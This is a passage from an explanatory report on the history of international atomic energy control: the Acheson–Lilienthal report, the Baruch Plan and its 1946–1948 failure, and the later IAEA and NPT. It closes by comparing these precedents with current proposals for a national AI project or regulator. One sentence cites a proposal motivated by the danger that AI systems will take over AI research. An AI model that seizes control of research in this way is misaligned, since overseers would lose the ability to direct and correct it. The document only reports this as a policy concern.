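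The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting. A government that meant to cheat would conceal any new process it discovered, and inspectors unaware of the process would hardly know what type of factory to look for. But the consultants doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. They compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

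Inspectors would also cause friction, because foreigners with special privileges would be questioning citizens and seeing industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. A government that suspected its neighbor of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret program. The consultants saw national rivalry over materials that could so easily become weapons as "the heart of the difficulty."

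*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, points out that much of this argument rests on political and organizational judgments rather than technology. The consultants could show from physics that inspectors would have to cover every stage, but not that good scientists would refuse the work, a claim they supported mainly with analogies.

In a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, printed by the Department of State, military staff agreed that a country with an atomic industry was close to being able to build a bomb, and they saw no realistic system of inspection yet. But they drew a different conclusion and wanted to keep information about industrial uses secret, like information about the bomb.

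### How ownership would expose a violation

The consultants proposed to change what counted as a violation by letting only the Atomic Development Authority mine uranium. Any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owners intended, and the consultants called such a mine a "red light." The same would be true of any reactor or separation plant outside the Authority. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to establish what the ore was for, and a government can hide its purpose more easily than a mine.

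Ownership had two further advantages. Mining is the first step in the process, so detecting a violation there would give other countries the longest warning. Nations would also have less reason to compete for ore or plants that none of them could lawfully own.

The Authority would still have to find any illegal mines. It would keep surveying the world's uranium and thorium, and its geologists would need access to every region where the ore might occur. The consultants expected the search area to shrink as surveys ruled places out, because rich deposits seemed to form only under special conditions. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. The consultants conceded that a government might hide a single mine or plant, but they thought it could not hide everything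 needed to turn ore into a significant number of bombs.

That was plausible for a country that foreigners could visit. But Wu quotes a historian who judged that between 1946 and 1954 virtually no foreigners could enter the Soviet Union except diplomats and Communists. The Soviet government was also mining ore with less than 0.1 percent uranium, so surveyors who looked only for rich deposits could have missed mines that mattered. Ownership made a mine much easier to judge once it was found, but surveyors would still have had to search a country that might not cooperate.

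### Why the Authority would do research

The consultants wanted the Authority to be the best-informed atomic organization in the world. If a new process could enrich uranium in a small building, the Authority needed to know before anyone used it in secret. It could learn this only by doing the research itself. The consultants also thought that the chance to develop a new field would attract scientists who would be put off by pure police work.

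The Authority's development work would make inspection easier. The Authority could leave a uranium deposit alone if its output would be hard to audit, or choose an enrichment method because it was easy to monitor. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice and would notice anything suspicious while there.

Although its purpose was to prevent atomic war, the Authority would have been the only organization in the world legally allowed to research atomic explosives, including how to make better bombs. The consultants believed that ignorance of what such weapons could do was dangerous, that a ban on studying them would be hard to enforce, and that rival nations should not be left to do the work.

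### Dangerous and safe activities

To decide what the Authority had to own, the consultants identified three problems that any bomb program must solve: obtaining raw material, producing enough fissile material of suitable quality, and making it into a weapon. They considered an activity dangerous if it solved any of these problems or could do so after minor changes.

| Activity | Classification | Reason or conditions |
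|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium-235 | Dangerous | Produces fissile material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces fissile material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | No limits needed for security |
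| Running small reactors for research or to make radioactive isotopes | Safe | Licensed, low in power, and fueled with material treated to make it unsuitable for bombs |
| Running power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts | Safe, but marginal | Treated fuel, no added uranium or thorium, approved designs and frequent visits |

The Acheson–Lilienthal report did not propose giving the Authority a complete monopoly. Its chapter on dividing work between the Authority and others, reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains that such a monopoly would be "hard to live under." The restrictions would irritate people, encourage deceit and eventually cost the whole system support. Independent laboratories and companies would also keep the Authority's experts in touch with outsiders and help prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding."

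However, the safe activities depended on the dangerous ones. Only the Authority's plants could make the fuel for licensed power reactors, and those plants would generate about as much power as the licensed reactors. No private or national power reactor could start for several years, because the Authority would first have to make enough fuel. The consultants also expected new discoveries to move activities between the categories, and they wanted the Authority to keep reviewing the boundary.

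### Denaturing

Denaturing was supposed to make reactor fuel safe. It meant mixing the fissile material with another isotope of the same element, such as adding uranium-238 to uranium-235, so that the mixture would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot remove the added isotope, so a government that wanted to reverse the process would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though a smaller one.

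For security reasons, the published report could not give the technical details, and some readers mistook denaturing for a complete solution. Groves gathered Manhattan Project scientists to correct this, and the Department of State (1946) released their statement on April 9. The twelve signers included Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and Luis Alvarez, as well as Oppenheimer and Thomas from the Board of Consultants.

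They estimated that building a separation plant and recovering enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, but only "some months" if a country already had such a plant. They therefore warned against counting on even one year unless there was good reason to believe that no such plant existed. They added that some denatured material could still make a weapon, though a much less effective one, but they thought denaturing would probably still be useful as part of the larger plan.

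Power reactors depended on denaturing much more than small research reactors and tracers, which involved too little material for a bomb. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run every power reactor, creating much of the total monopoly that the consultants wanted to avoid. If nations had run them instead, they would have held large amounts of material usable in bombs, and inspectors would again have had to judge their intentions. Wu notes that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice by 1972, and she treats it as a case in which a scientific forecast would have failed the diplomats who relied on it.

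### Strategic balance

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries could either trust American intentions or build secret plants of their own. The consultants proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance," so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on other countries having similar plants within their own borders as protection against a seizure. It did not expect guards to prevent one, because a United Nations force could be little more than a token against the host country's army. The Authority would also keep stockpiles small, store material in denatured or dilute form where practicable, and design plants that were hard to convert.

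If the Authority had equal sets of plants in five countries, a government that sent troops to seize the set on its territory would gain a reactor complex, a separation plant and a share of the world's fissile material, but no finished bombs. The other four governments would learn of the seizure at once and could take over the plants on their own territory, which together would have four times as much capacity.

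The consultants thought an attacker would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect a war. Their other estimates, combined with those in the scientists' statement, suggest that how much warning there would be would depend on what the attacker had seized.

| What the government has | What it still has to do | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed power reactor with denatured fuel | Remove and clean the fuel, separate the isotopes, and build weapons plants | Two to three years for a few bombs |
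| Denatured material but no separation plant | Build the plant and process the material | One to three years for a significant number of bombs |
| Denatured material and a working separation plant | Process the material and make the weapons | Some months before significant production |

The last case is the most worrying, because strategic balance required the Authority to put separation plants in several countries. A government that seized one could need much less than a year to make a bomb, especially if it had secretly designed one beforehand. Other governments with the same plants could work just as fast, but only if they acted promptly, and countries without plants would have to depend on those that had them. This response would itself end international control, since the four governments would be seizing the Authority's property to make bombs. The plan was meant to deter a seizure by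 leaving the seizer little advantage, and if deterrence failed, to give the other countries a fair start in the arms race that followed.

To maintain the strategic balance, the Authority would have to choose sites for its large plants based on security, even if other countries needed the electricity more. The consultants suggested that each host government take over the electricity at the plant and decide how to use it. Countries could bid for the licensed power reactors, and those with little coal, oil or water power would probably offer the most.

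### What the United States would give up, and when

The Authority could not take over everything at once. Acheson's committee expected it to gain control of physical assets in steps, starting with raw materials. The committee's covering letter also outlined four stages of disclosure.

| Stage | What the United States discloses | What the Authority controls |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation at the United Nations and ratification | The theoretical information needed to judge the plan | Nothing, since it does not yet exist |
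| The Authority is established | Most remaining scientific knowledge, and everything relevant to raw materials | Uranium and thorium, beginning with surveys |
| The Authority is ready to begin industrial production | The technology and know-how for its plants | Plants such as Oak Ridge and Hanford, with similar ones abroad |
| The Authority is ready to study explosives | How to build a bomb | Weapons research and, by the end, all fissile material and bombs |

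Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save as much as a year for a country able to build a bomb within five, though it doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could move so fast. The Soviet Union was already doing so and had obtained much of the information through spies, so the disclosures would probably have saved it less time than the committee estimated. The previous December, a panel of the project's senior scientists had sorted its secrets into three classes: those to release immediately, those to release eventually for the sake of American security even without international control, and those to keep secret until effective control existed. The consultants found that the negotiators would need some of the first class, about a third of the second, and none of the third.

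The consultants set few dates. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials first, because the rest of the plan depended on that control, but governments could negotiate most of the remaining schedule. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when negotiations began, or even when the Authority began operating. If the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have its plants and its lead over other countries.

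Other countries would therefore have opened their territory to surveyors and given up control of their ore while the United States still had bombs and might still be making more. The consultants treated the order of these steps as a diplomatic question that might determine whether nations accepted the plan, but not whether it worked. But the plan could not work unless the Soviet Union accepted it. In June, the Soviet delegate asked for nearly the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first.

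### Who could check the Authority

The consultants said little about who would run such a powerful organization. They explained in the chapter on organization, reproduced by Atomic Archive, that a detailed plan from one country would have no validity and that nations would have to write the charter together.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report suggested several checks on the Authority. A United Nations body, "perhaps the Security Council itself," would oversee it much as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw American agencies. The charter would define dangerous and safe activities as far as possible. It would also settle which changes needed the consent of individual nations, which needed only a United Nations body's approval, and which the Authority could make alone. The Authority would recruit staff from many countries, and governments would have a right to know what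 it was doing.

The consultants left open the serious questions of who would appoint or dismiss the Authority's directors, how the directors would vote, and where a government could appeal if it thought the Authority had treated it unfairly over a plant or a price. The Security Council was a doubtful overseer because any of its five permanent members could have vetoed a decision to correct the Authority when the Authority was serving that member's interests. Bernard Baruch later tried to remove the veto over punishments for violators, but that was a different problem from supervising the Authority itself.

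The consultants also wanted the same people to develop atomic energy and to guard against its misuse. The American AEC later combined promotion with regulation, and its safety decisions suffered when the two conflicted. The Authority would have had a similar reason to overlook faults in its own plants. But the AEC could use secrecy to hide its mistakes, whereas the consultants expected that once their plan was fully in operation, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy." Scientists in national and private laboratories would then have had the knowledge to challenge the Authority's claims.

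National governments would have been the strongest check on the Authority. It would have had no army and could not have defended a plant against its host country, so it was unlikely to become a world dictatorship. It was more likely to be too weak, or to come under the influence of the governments that supplied its money and senior staff. The consultants also left its initial financing to the negotiators.

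Acheson's committee defended the plan as the most constructive analysis of international control it had seen, and particularly liked that the proposed agency would do useful work as well as policing. In a 1948 article that Wu quotes, Oppenheimer argued that atomic weapons had only ever seemed controllable if people of many nationalities worked closely together. He thought atomic energy was unusually well suited to such collaboration because the science was already international and no established national systems stood in the way.

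John Hancock, one of Baruch's advisers, objected to keeping the consultants on for the negotiations. He complained that scientists carried the inflexibility of their own field into politics, although only two of the five consultants were scientists. Bohr's criticism was more fundamental. He had always believed that control required an open world, and according to The New York Review of Books he was "quite absolute" about it. The consultants expected openness to grow as nations worked together in the Authority. By 1950 Bohr had concluded from the failed negotiations that a decisive step toward openness had to come first, and he thought the countries with the most atomic knowledge to offer should take it.

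## The Baruch Plan and its failure

On March 18, 1946, the day after Acheson's committee finished its work, Truman named Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. According to Wu, the administration apparently hoped that his standing at home would give it more freedom to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that the United States would not disclose anything without safeguards or agree to anything without Congress's consent.

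Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which he feared would make him a "messenger boy." He chose his own advisers, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticize what he did.

### What Baruch changed

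Baruch kept the consultants' basic design, and his largest addition was penalties for violations. The consultants had left penalties out because they thought a serious violation would probably lead to war, and that technical advisers should not be the ones to say how to start one. They saw their plan as a warning system. The consultants and Acheson's committee unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they did not think would work, when they met Baruch's team. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz also had doubts. Baruch pressed Secretary of State James Byrnes anyway and eventually won Truman's approval.

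Baruch also proposed that the veto should not apply to atomic violations, so that violators could not use it to protect themselves. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block a decision to punish anyone. According to Gosling, Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide instead. This reversed the American position of 1945, when the United States had insisted on the veto because officials would not let other countries order American forces into action.

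Baruch moved away from international ownership of mines. Searls doubted that one body could manage all the world's uranium, and mining executives warned that an international employer would upset wages and be impossible to run. Hancock added that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of mines their economies depended on, and would not give those mines up. Baruch therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a vague word that let private and national companies go on mining under the Authority's rules. The Authority would own the ore once it was mined. The change weakened the consultants' idea that any mine outside the Authority would be a "red light", because inspectors would now have to check whether a mine had permission and whether all its ore reached the Authority.

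Baruch also gave more weight to an early survey of raw materials, which the consultants had already put first. He said that nobody could plan fairly for producing and distributing uranium until everyone knew where it was. For the Soviet Union, this meant foreigners would learn about its ore before it learned how the Authority would share out fuel and plants.

Baruch presented the plan at the UNAEC's first meeting on June 14. He opened by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead." He asked for penalties for five offenses: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its license. He suggested that individuals might be punished on the principles then applied to German leaders at Nuremberg. "There must be no veto," he said, "to protect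 those who violate their solemn agreements." He explained that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to make them. It would do so only after the control system was in "effective operation" and nations had agreed on punishments. Baruch did not say how anyone would decide whether the system was working.

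Time's *Faces to the Sun* described a warm reception in the hall, but in private many delegates called the veto clause "unrealistic."

### The Soviet plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on June 19 by proposing a treaty banning atomic weapons, set out in a three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months and, as *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported at the time, pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. He also proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to make countries comply.

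| Question | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | A working control system, then the end of American bombs | A ban and the destruction of all bombs, then a control system |
| Who inspects? | The Authority's staff, with free access to every country | Nobody at first; a committee would study methods |
| Who punishes? | The Security Council, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, and the Security Council with the veto |
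| What does the United States give up first? | Some scientific information | All its bombs |
| What does the Soviet Union give up first? | Secrecy about its uranium and thorium | Its right to build a bomb, on its word alone |

In *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report from August, Gromyko said the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He believed only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. In *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), the Otago Daily Times objected that the Soviet plan banned atomic weapons but allowed no inspection or penalty without the Security Council's approval, which seemed unlikely.

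### The order of steps as a bargaining problem

Each government wanted the other to take the riskiest step first. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that the other side will withdraw after a given step. If the plan goes on to succeed, the government gains *G*; if the other side withdraws, it loses *L*. The step is worth taking only if

(1 − p)·G > p·L.

A government that puts *p* at one-half can accept a loss almost as large as the gain. If it puts *p* at nine-tenths, the loss must be less than one-ninth of the gain. The more the two governments distrusted each other, the less either could risk at any one step.

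The table applies this reasoning to both plans.

| Step | American loss if the Soviet Union then withdrew | Soviet loss if the United States then withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| **Baruch:** treaty and uranium survey | Some scientific secrets and perhaps a little of its lead | Secrecy about its ore and the surrounding country |
| **Baruch:** Authority takes over uranium and plants, and builds plants abroad | Much of its lead, since the Soviet Union could seize plants on its own soil | Years of work on its own bomb, while the United States still had bombs |
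| **Baruch:** United States disposes of its bombs | Its main counterweight to the Soviet army | Little more, though Americans would have more experience if both raced to build bombs |
| **Gromyko:** ban and destruction of bombs | Its bombs, with no way to check for a secret Soviet program | Any work it had really stopped, while the United States kept its plants |
| **Gromyko:** control system | Secrecy about its plants | Secrecy about its mines, laboratories and territory |

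Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have faced its greatest risk in the middle, when it had given up its own program but the United States still had bombs. The United States would not have faced its greatest risk until the end, after it had had years to see whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promises. Acheson had wanted this advantage. He expected the first stage to show whether everyone was "playing pool," and if it revealed bad faith, the United States would go no further.

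Gromyko's plan put the ban before inspection, so the United States would have taken its largest loss first. Vannevar Bush had already warned that giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger, because it had kept its large army. The American army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946 and had about 1.4 million left at the end of June. The ban would have left Oak Ridge and Hanford standing, which somewhat reduced the risk. If the Soviet Union had then refused inspection, the United States could have started making bombs again, though it would have had none in the meantime.

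A compromise would have required the United States to give up something valuable early, but not everything. Bush and Groves had once suggested metal bars that would be open to inspection, but Baruch's speech offered nothing similar. He said only that the United States would hand over its atomic activities as each stage required, and American delegates never specified the stage at which it would give up its bombs.

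The inequality assumes that both governments gained from successful control. If Stalin preferred having his own bomb to a world where nobody had one, *G* was negative for him, and no order of steps could have persuaded him to accept control.

### The talks of 1946

Both sides had written part of their position into the UNAEC's mandate before the talks began. In Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet government accepted the American demand that the commission proceed "by separate stages." In return, the United States and Britain agreed that the commission would answer to the Security Council on security matters. The commission could recommend a plan by majority vote, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Council.

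The Soviet press presented Gromyko's proposal as an answer to the American one. On June 22 the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported to Washington that the press had quoted most of Gromyko's speech and had also carried news that other governments approved of Baruch's plan.

In July the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, to test their effects on warships. The first test came less than three weeks after Baruch offered to give up the bomb. The tests broke no promise, since his plan let the United States keep its bombs until the end of the process, but Wu thinks they may have made Soviet officials doubt American pledges. That month Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. The United States kept making atomic bombs throughout the talks.

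The Soviet program also continued, and its scientists started their first reactor five days before the UNAEC voted. Neither government had proposed a pause during the negotiations.

In late July Gromyko told the UNAEC's main working committee that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts." He said inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. The committee put the political dispute aside and asked a group of scientists whether control was technically possible. On October 2 they reported that they knew of no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet scientist agreed only conditionally, because most of the group's information came from published American reports and he considered it incomplete.

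Some Americans also wanted a different approach. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace publicly called for more cooperation with the Soviet Union, and Baruch complained that this undermined his position. Truman asked Wallace to resign in September.

In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to trace how the Soviet position changed that autumn. On October 12 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrenti Beria. He warned that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose any kind of verification. On October 28 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

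Molotov told the UN General Assembly on October 29 that Baruch's plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and that other countries might answer American atomic bombs with their own. On November 7 he reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control, and he suggested adding a call for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin approved two days later. Under the Council, the bodies would be subject to the Soviet veto, although Molotov later accepted that their daily decisions need not be unanimous.

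### The vote of December 30

Baruch began pressing for a decision on December 5. In his draft, he accepted that a treaty must outlaw atomic weapons but argued that a ban alone could not ensure the peaceful use of atomic energy. Gromyko cabled the draft to Moscow, and the Wilson Center has published it in translation. Gromyko stopped taking part in the discussions on December 17, saying he needed more time to study the draft.

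The UNAEC voted in Lake Success, New York, on December 30 (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for a report that contained Baruch's main principles, including the ban on vetoes. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Department of Energy and Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, date the vote to December 31, the deadline for sending the report to the Security Council.

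The vote adopted a recommendation for the Security Council to consider, not a treaty. The report called for prohibiting the bomb as part of a larger treaty, though the Department of Energy explains the Soviet abstention by saying that the plan contained no prohibition. Gromyko's speech that day, however, was mainly about the veto. He argued that removing the veto contradicted the Charter, and he dismissed as "light-minded" Baruch's remark that only would-be violators wanted to keep it.

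In the same speech Gromyko repeated Molotov's concession, saying it was "indisputable" that inspection bodies should decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases." The delegates did not explore which cases he meant. The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately, which would have shown how far the members agreed on the rest, but he dropped the idea.

Baruch and his team resigned within days. He told Truman that one person should now represent the United States on both the UNAEC and the Security Council. Time reported that Baruch and Byrnes had disagreed about how much importance to give the veto.

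### The end of the UNAEC

In March 1947 the Security Council sent the plan back to the UNAEC. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, which the majority rejected, and in June it presented fuller proposals. Under these, countries would keep their own mines and plants, and an international commission would inspect them periodically but could not station inspectors in a country permanently. The majority objected that the proposals offered almost no way to find undeclared plants.

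In its second report, in September 1947, the UNAEC tried to address the fear that the Authority would have too much power. It described the Authority as a trustee that would hold uranium, fuel and dangerous plants on behalf of all the members. The treaty would set how plants and stockpiles were divided among countries, rather than leaving this to the Authority's managers. The report included 21 proposals on inspection alone, some of which would require inspectors to obtain a warrant or special consent before certain searches. These were serious answers to questions the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had left open, but the Soviet government objected to international ownership in any form. This time it voted against the report, and Poland abstained.

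In its third report, in May 1948, the UN Atomic Energy Commission announced a deadlock and asked to suspend the talks. Before the Security Council discussed the report, Secretary of State George Marshall instructed the American delegation to draw the world's attention to the soundness of the majority's plan and the Soviet refusal to accept it (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*, 1948). He added that in the "unlikely event" that the Soviet Union voted yes, the Council should adjourn until Washington sent further instructions. On June 22 nine members voted to approve the commission's reports. Ukraine and the Soviet Union voted against, and the Soviet vote counted as a veto.

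That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its vote could not bind anyone. The Assembly insisted on further talks, which soon broke down, and the UNAEC suspended its work in November 1949, after the Soviet test. The Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

### Why the talks failed

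Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined," meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it once had. Wu reaches a similar conclusion by considering what any effective system would have required. It had to let foreigners into the Soviet Union and take the bomb away from the United States, and she doubts that either government could have accepted this without profoundly changing its ideas about sovereignty and security.

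Others blame Baruch. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, argued that the veto clause let the Soviet Union reject the plan for "the wrong reason." The Soviet Union could defend the Charter, which many countries supported, without explaining why it opposed international ownership and inspection. Bechhoefer thought that following up Gromyko's offer of majority voting would have shifted the argument to the Authority's powers, a less sensitive subject. He dated this missed opportunity to 1947, but Kihss's report shows that Gromyko had made the offer while Baruch was still in charge.

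The veto clause was also of little practical use. If the Soviet Union or the United States had broken the treaty, enforcing it would have meant a major war, and removing the veto would not have made that war easier to fight. The United States valued its own veto too. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of armed force. American senators would probably have resisted the concession Baruch asked of the Soviet Union if an American ally had been accused of breaking the treaty.

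Baruch's confidence may have made him less willing to compromise. Williams quotes him as saying that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't." His confidence depended partly on the belief that the American monopoly would last. However, Gromyko rejected far more than the veto clause. He called international ownership, an idea that came from the consultants, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable." Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, but they had not agreed to its terms. Without Baruch's changes, the talks might have lasted longer and revealed more about what the Soviet government would accept, but negotiators would still have had to settle ownership, inspection and the order of steps.

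The best evidence about Stalin's intentions is indirect. Holloway points out that Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, before the talks started, and wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. It therefore made sense for him to criticize Baruch's plan while offering a coherent alternative. Gromyko, who knew the Soviet position from the inside, said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. But Gromyko was speaking forty years later, and it suited him to describe both leaders as equally unwilling. In the cables, Stalin and Molotov adjust their proposals to answer American criticism, but they don't discuss what terms might have led Stalin to stop his program, perhaps because the Americans had offered none that he needed to take seriously.

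There is also good evidence that both sides negotiated for an audience. Molotov asked Stalin to add inspection because they were losing the argument without it. In his 1948 instructions, Marshall told American delegates what to do if the Soviet Union refused, but almost nothing about what to do if it agreed. Bechhoefer wrote that by January 1947 the American army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance "would leave the United States naked." But Marshall's instructions came two years after Baruch's speech, when hardly anyone expected agreement, so they cannot show that the original offer was insincere. The consultants had worked for weeks on details that a propaganda exercise would not have needed.

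An earlier and more private approach might have had a better chance. Oppenheimer later criticized the United States for relying on UN meetings instead of dealing directly with top Soviet leaders, much as Stimson had advised in September 1945. Joseph Lieberman, who wrote a history of the talks before becoming a senator, suggested that American recognition of a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe might have helped persuade Stalin to admit inspectors. Wu considers this impossible to prove or disprove. Stalin would still have had to trust a country that had bombs when he had none, and the evidence suggests he preferred to build his own.

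### From ownership to inspection

By the early 1950s, international ownership would have had to cover several countries' programs, because the Soviet Union and Britain had built their own bombs. Prospectors had also found far more uranium than the consultants had expected, so no agency could hope to control the mines.

President Eisenhower tried a more modest approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on December 8, 1953. He offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons, and proposed an international agency to distribute nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The Soviet government first dismissed the idea as propaganda but later joined the negotiations, partly because it did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear work abroad. It then supported India and other developing countries that opposed strict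 inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Summerscales describes it as a weaker successor to the Atomic Development Authority. Countries own their reactors, enrichment plants and nuclear material, and the IAEA checks how they use them. Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, using instruments that can identify nuclear material without damaging it. Many of the instruments came from Los Alamos, where all IAEA inspectors train. Wu observed in 1972 that the inspectors were professional accountants of nuclear material, the kind of job the consultants had thought able scientists would refuse.

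The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament but had no deadline for giving up their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and had to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In exchange, they kept the right to develop peaceful nuclear energy.

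Far more governments could accept the new system than Baruch's plan, but it brought back the problem that ownership was meant to solve, because inspectors again have to judge what a legal plant is for. Sharing technology also increased the number of countries that could try to build weapons. Summerscales counts India and Pakistan, neither of which had joined the treaty, among those that received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons.

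Inspection is easier than it was in 1946. Satellites, seismic monitors and air sampling can now detect some activities from outside a country's borders, which has gradually made the Soviet objection to foreign visitors less important. Punishment has changed much less. When the IAEA's governing board finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the matter to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can still veto a penalty.

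## What the national precedents say about a single AI project

Since 2024, Americans have used the country's nuclear history to argue for a secret AI project, public ownership of AI companies, a new regulator and a new committee of Congress. Most of these proposals would not create a single authority.

### Who cites the nuclear precedents

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, set off much of the debate with a long essay in 2024. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be considering a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that they would decide to start one. His main argument was the danger of theft. Anyone who has a model's weights, which Lawfare describes as the billions of numbers that make it up, can run a copy with enough computing power. Aschenbrenner thought that discoveries that make training cheaper would become state secrets too. A reader commenting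 on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to his essay, pointed out that researchers who know of those discoveries would then have to join the secret project. The reply argues that governments can keep a military lead without taking over a whole industry.

The congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" that November proposed a looser arrangement, in which the government would give leading AI companies multiyear contracts. Officials have since used the comparison mostly to convey urgency. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses AI to speed up scientific research, and described it in his order as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* points out that he could have compared it to the Apollo program or the Human Genome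 Project, neither of which aimed to build a weapon. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* also uses the name for a joint effort by government and industry.

In 2026 the discussion turned to ownership. On June 5, Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had recently argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take the companies without compensating their owners, though even the 1946 Act promised to compensate people who lost fissile material. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

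Others want to regulate private companies. *The AI Regulatory Commission*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, demand reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein bases it partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's licensing work, but he has not decided whether it should license AI models.

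On December 7, 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed a joint committee on AI modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. She also called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centers (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Slotkin (2026) wrote that the committee would have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry." The 1946 committee could only draft laws, which both chambers then had to pass. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes a similar proposal because of the danger that AI systems will take over AI research.

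| Proposal | Nuclear model | Would it create a single authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's AGI project | Manhattan Project | Yes, if the leading companies' work moved into it |
| The congressional commission's program | Manhattan Project | No; several companies would hold contracts |
| Genesis Mission | Manhattan Project | No; companies would keep their own models |
| Government shares in AI companies | None | No; the government would own part of several competitors |
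| Ackerman's seizure | None; he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction | Yes, if the state ran the companies as one body |
| Sunstein's commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No; private companies would build models under its rules |
| Slotkin's committee | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | No; Congress would oversee private companies |

### The argument against one project

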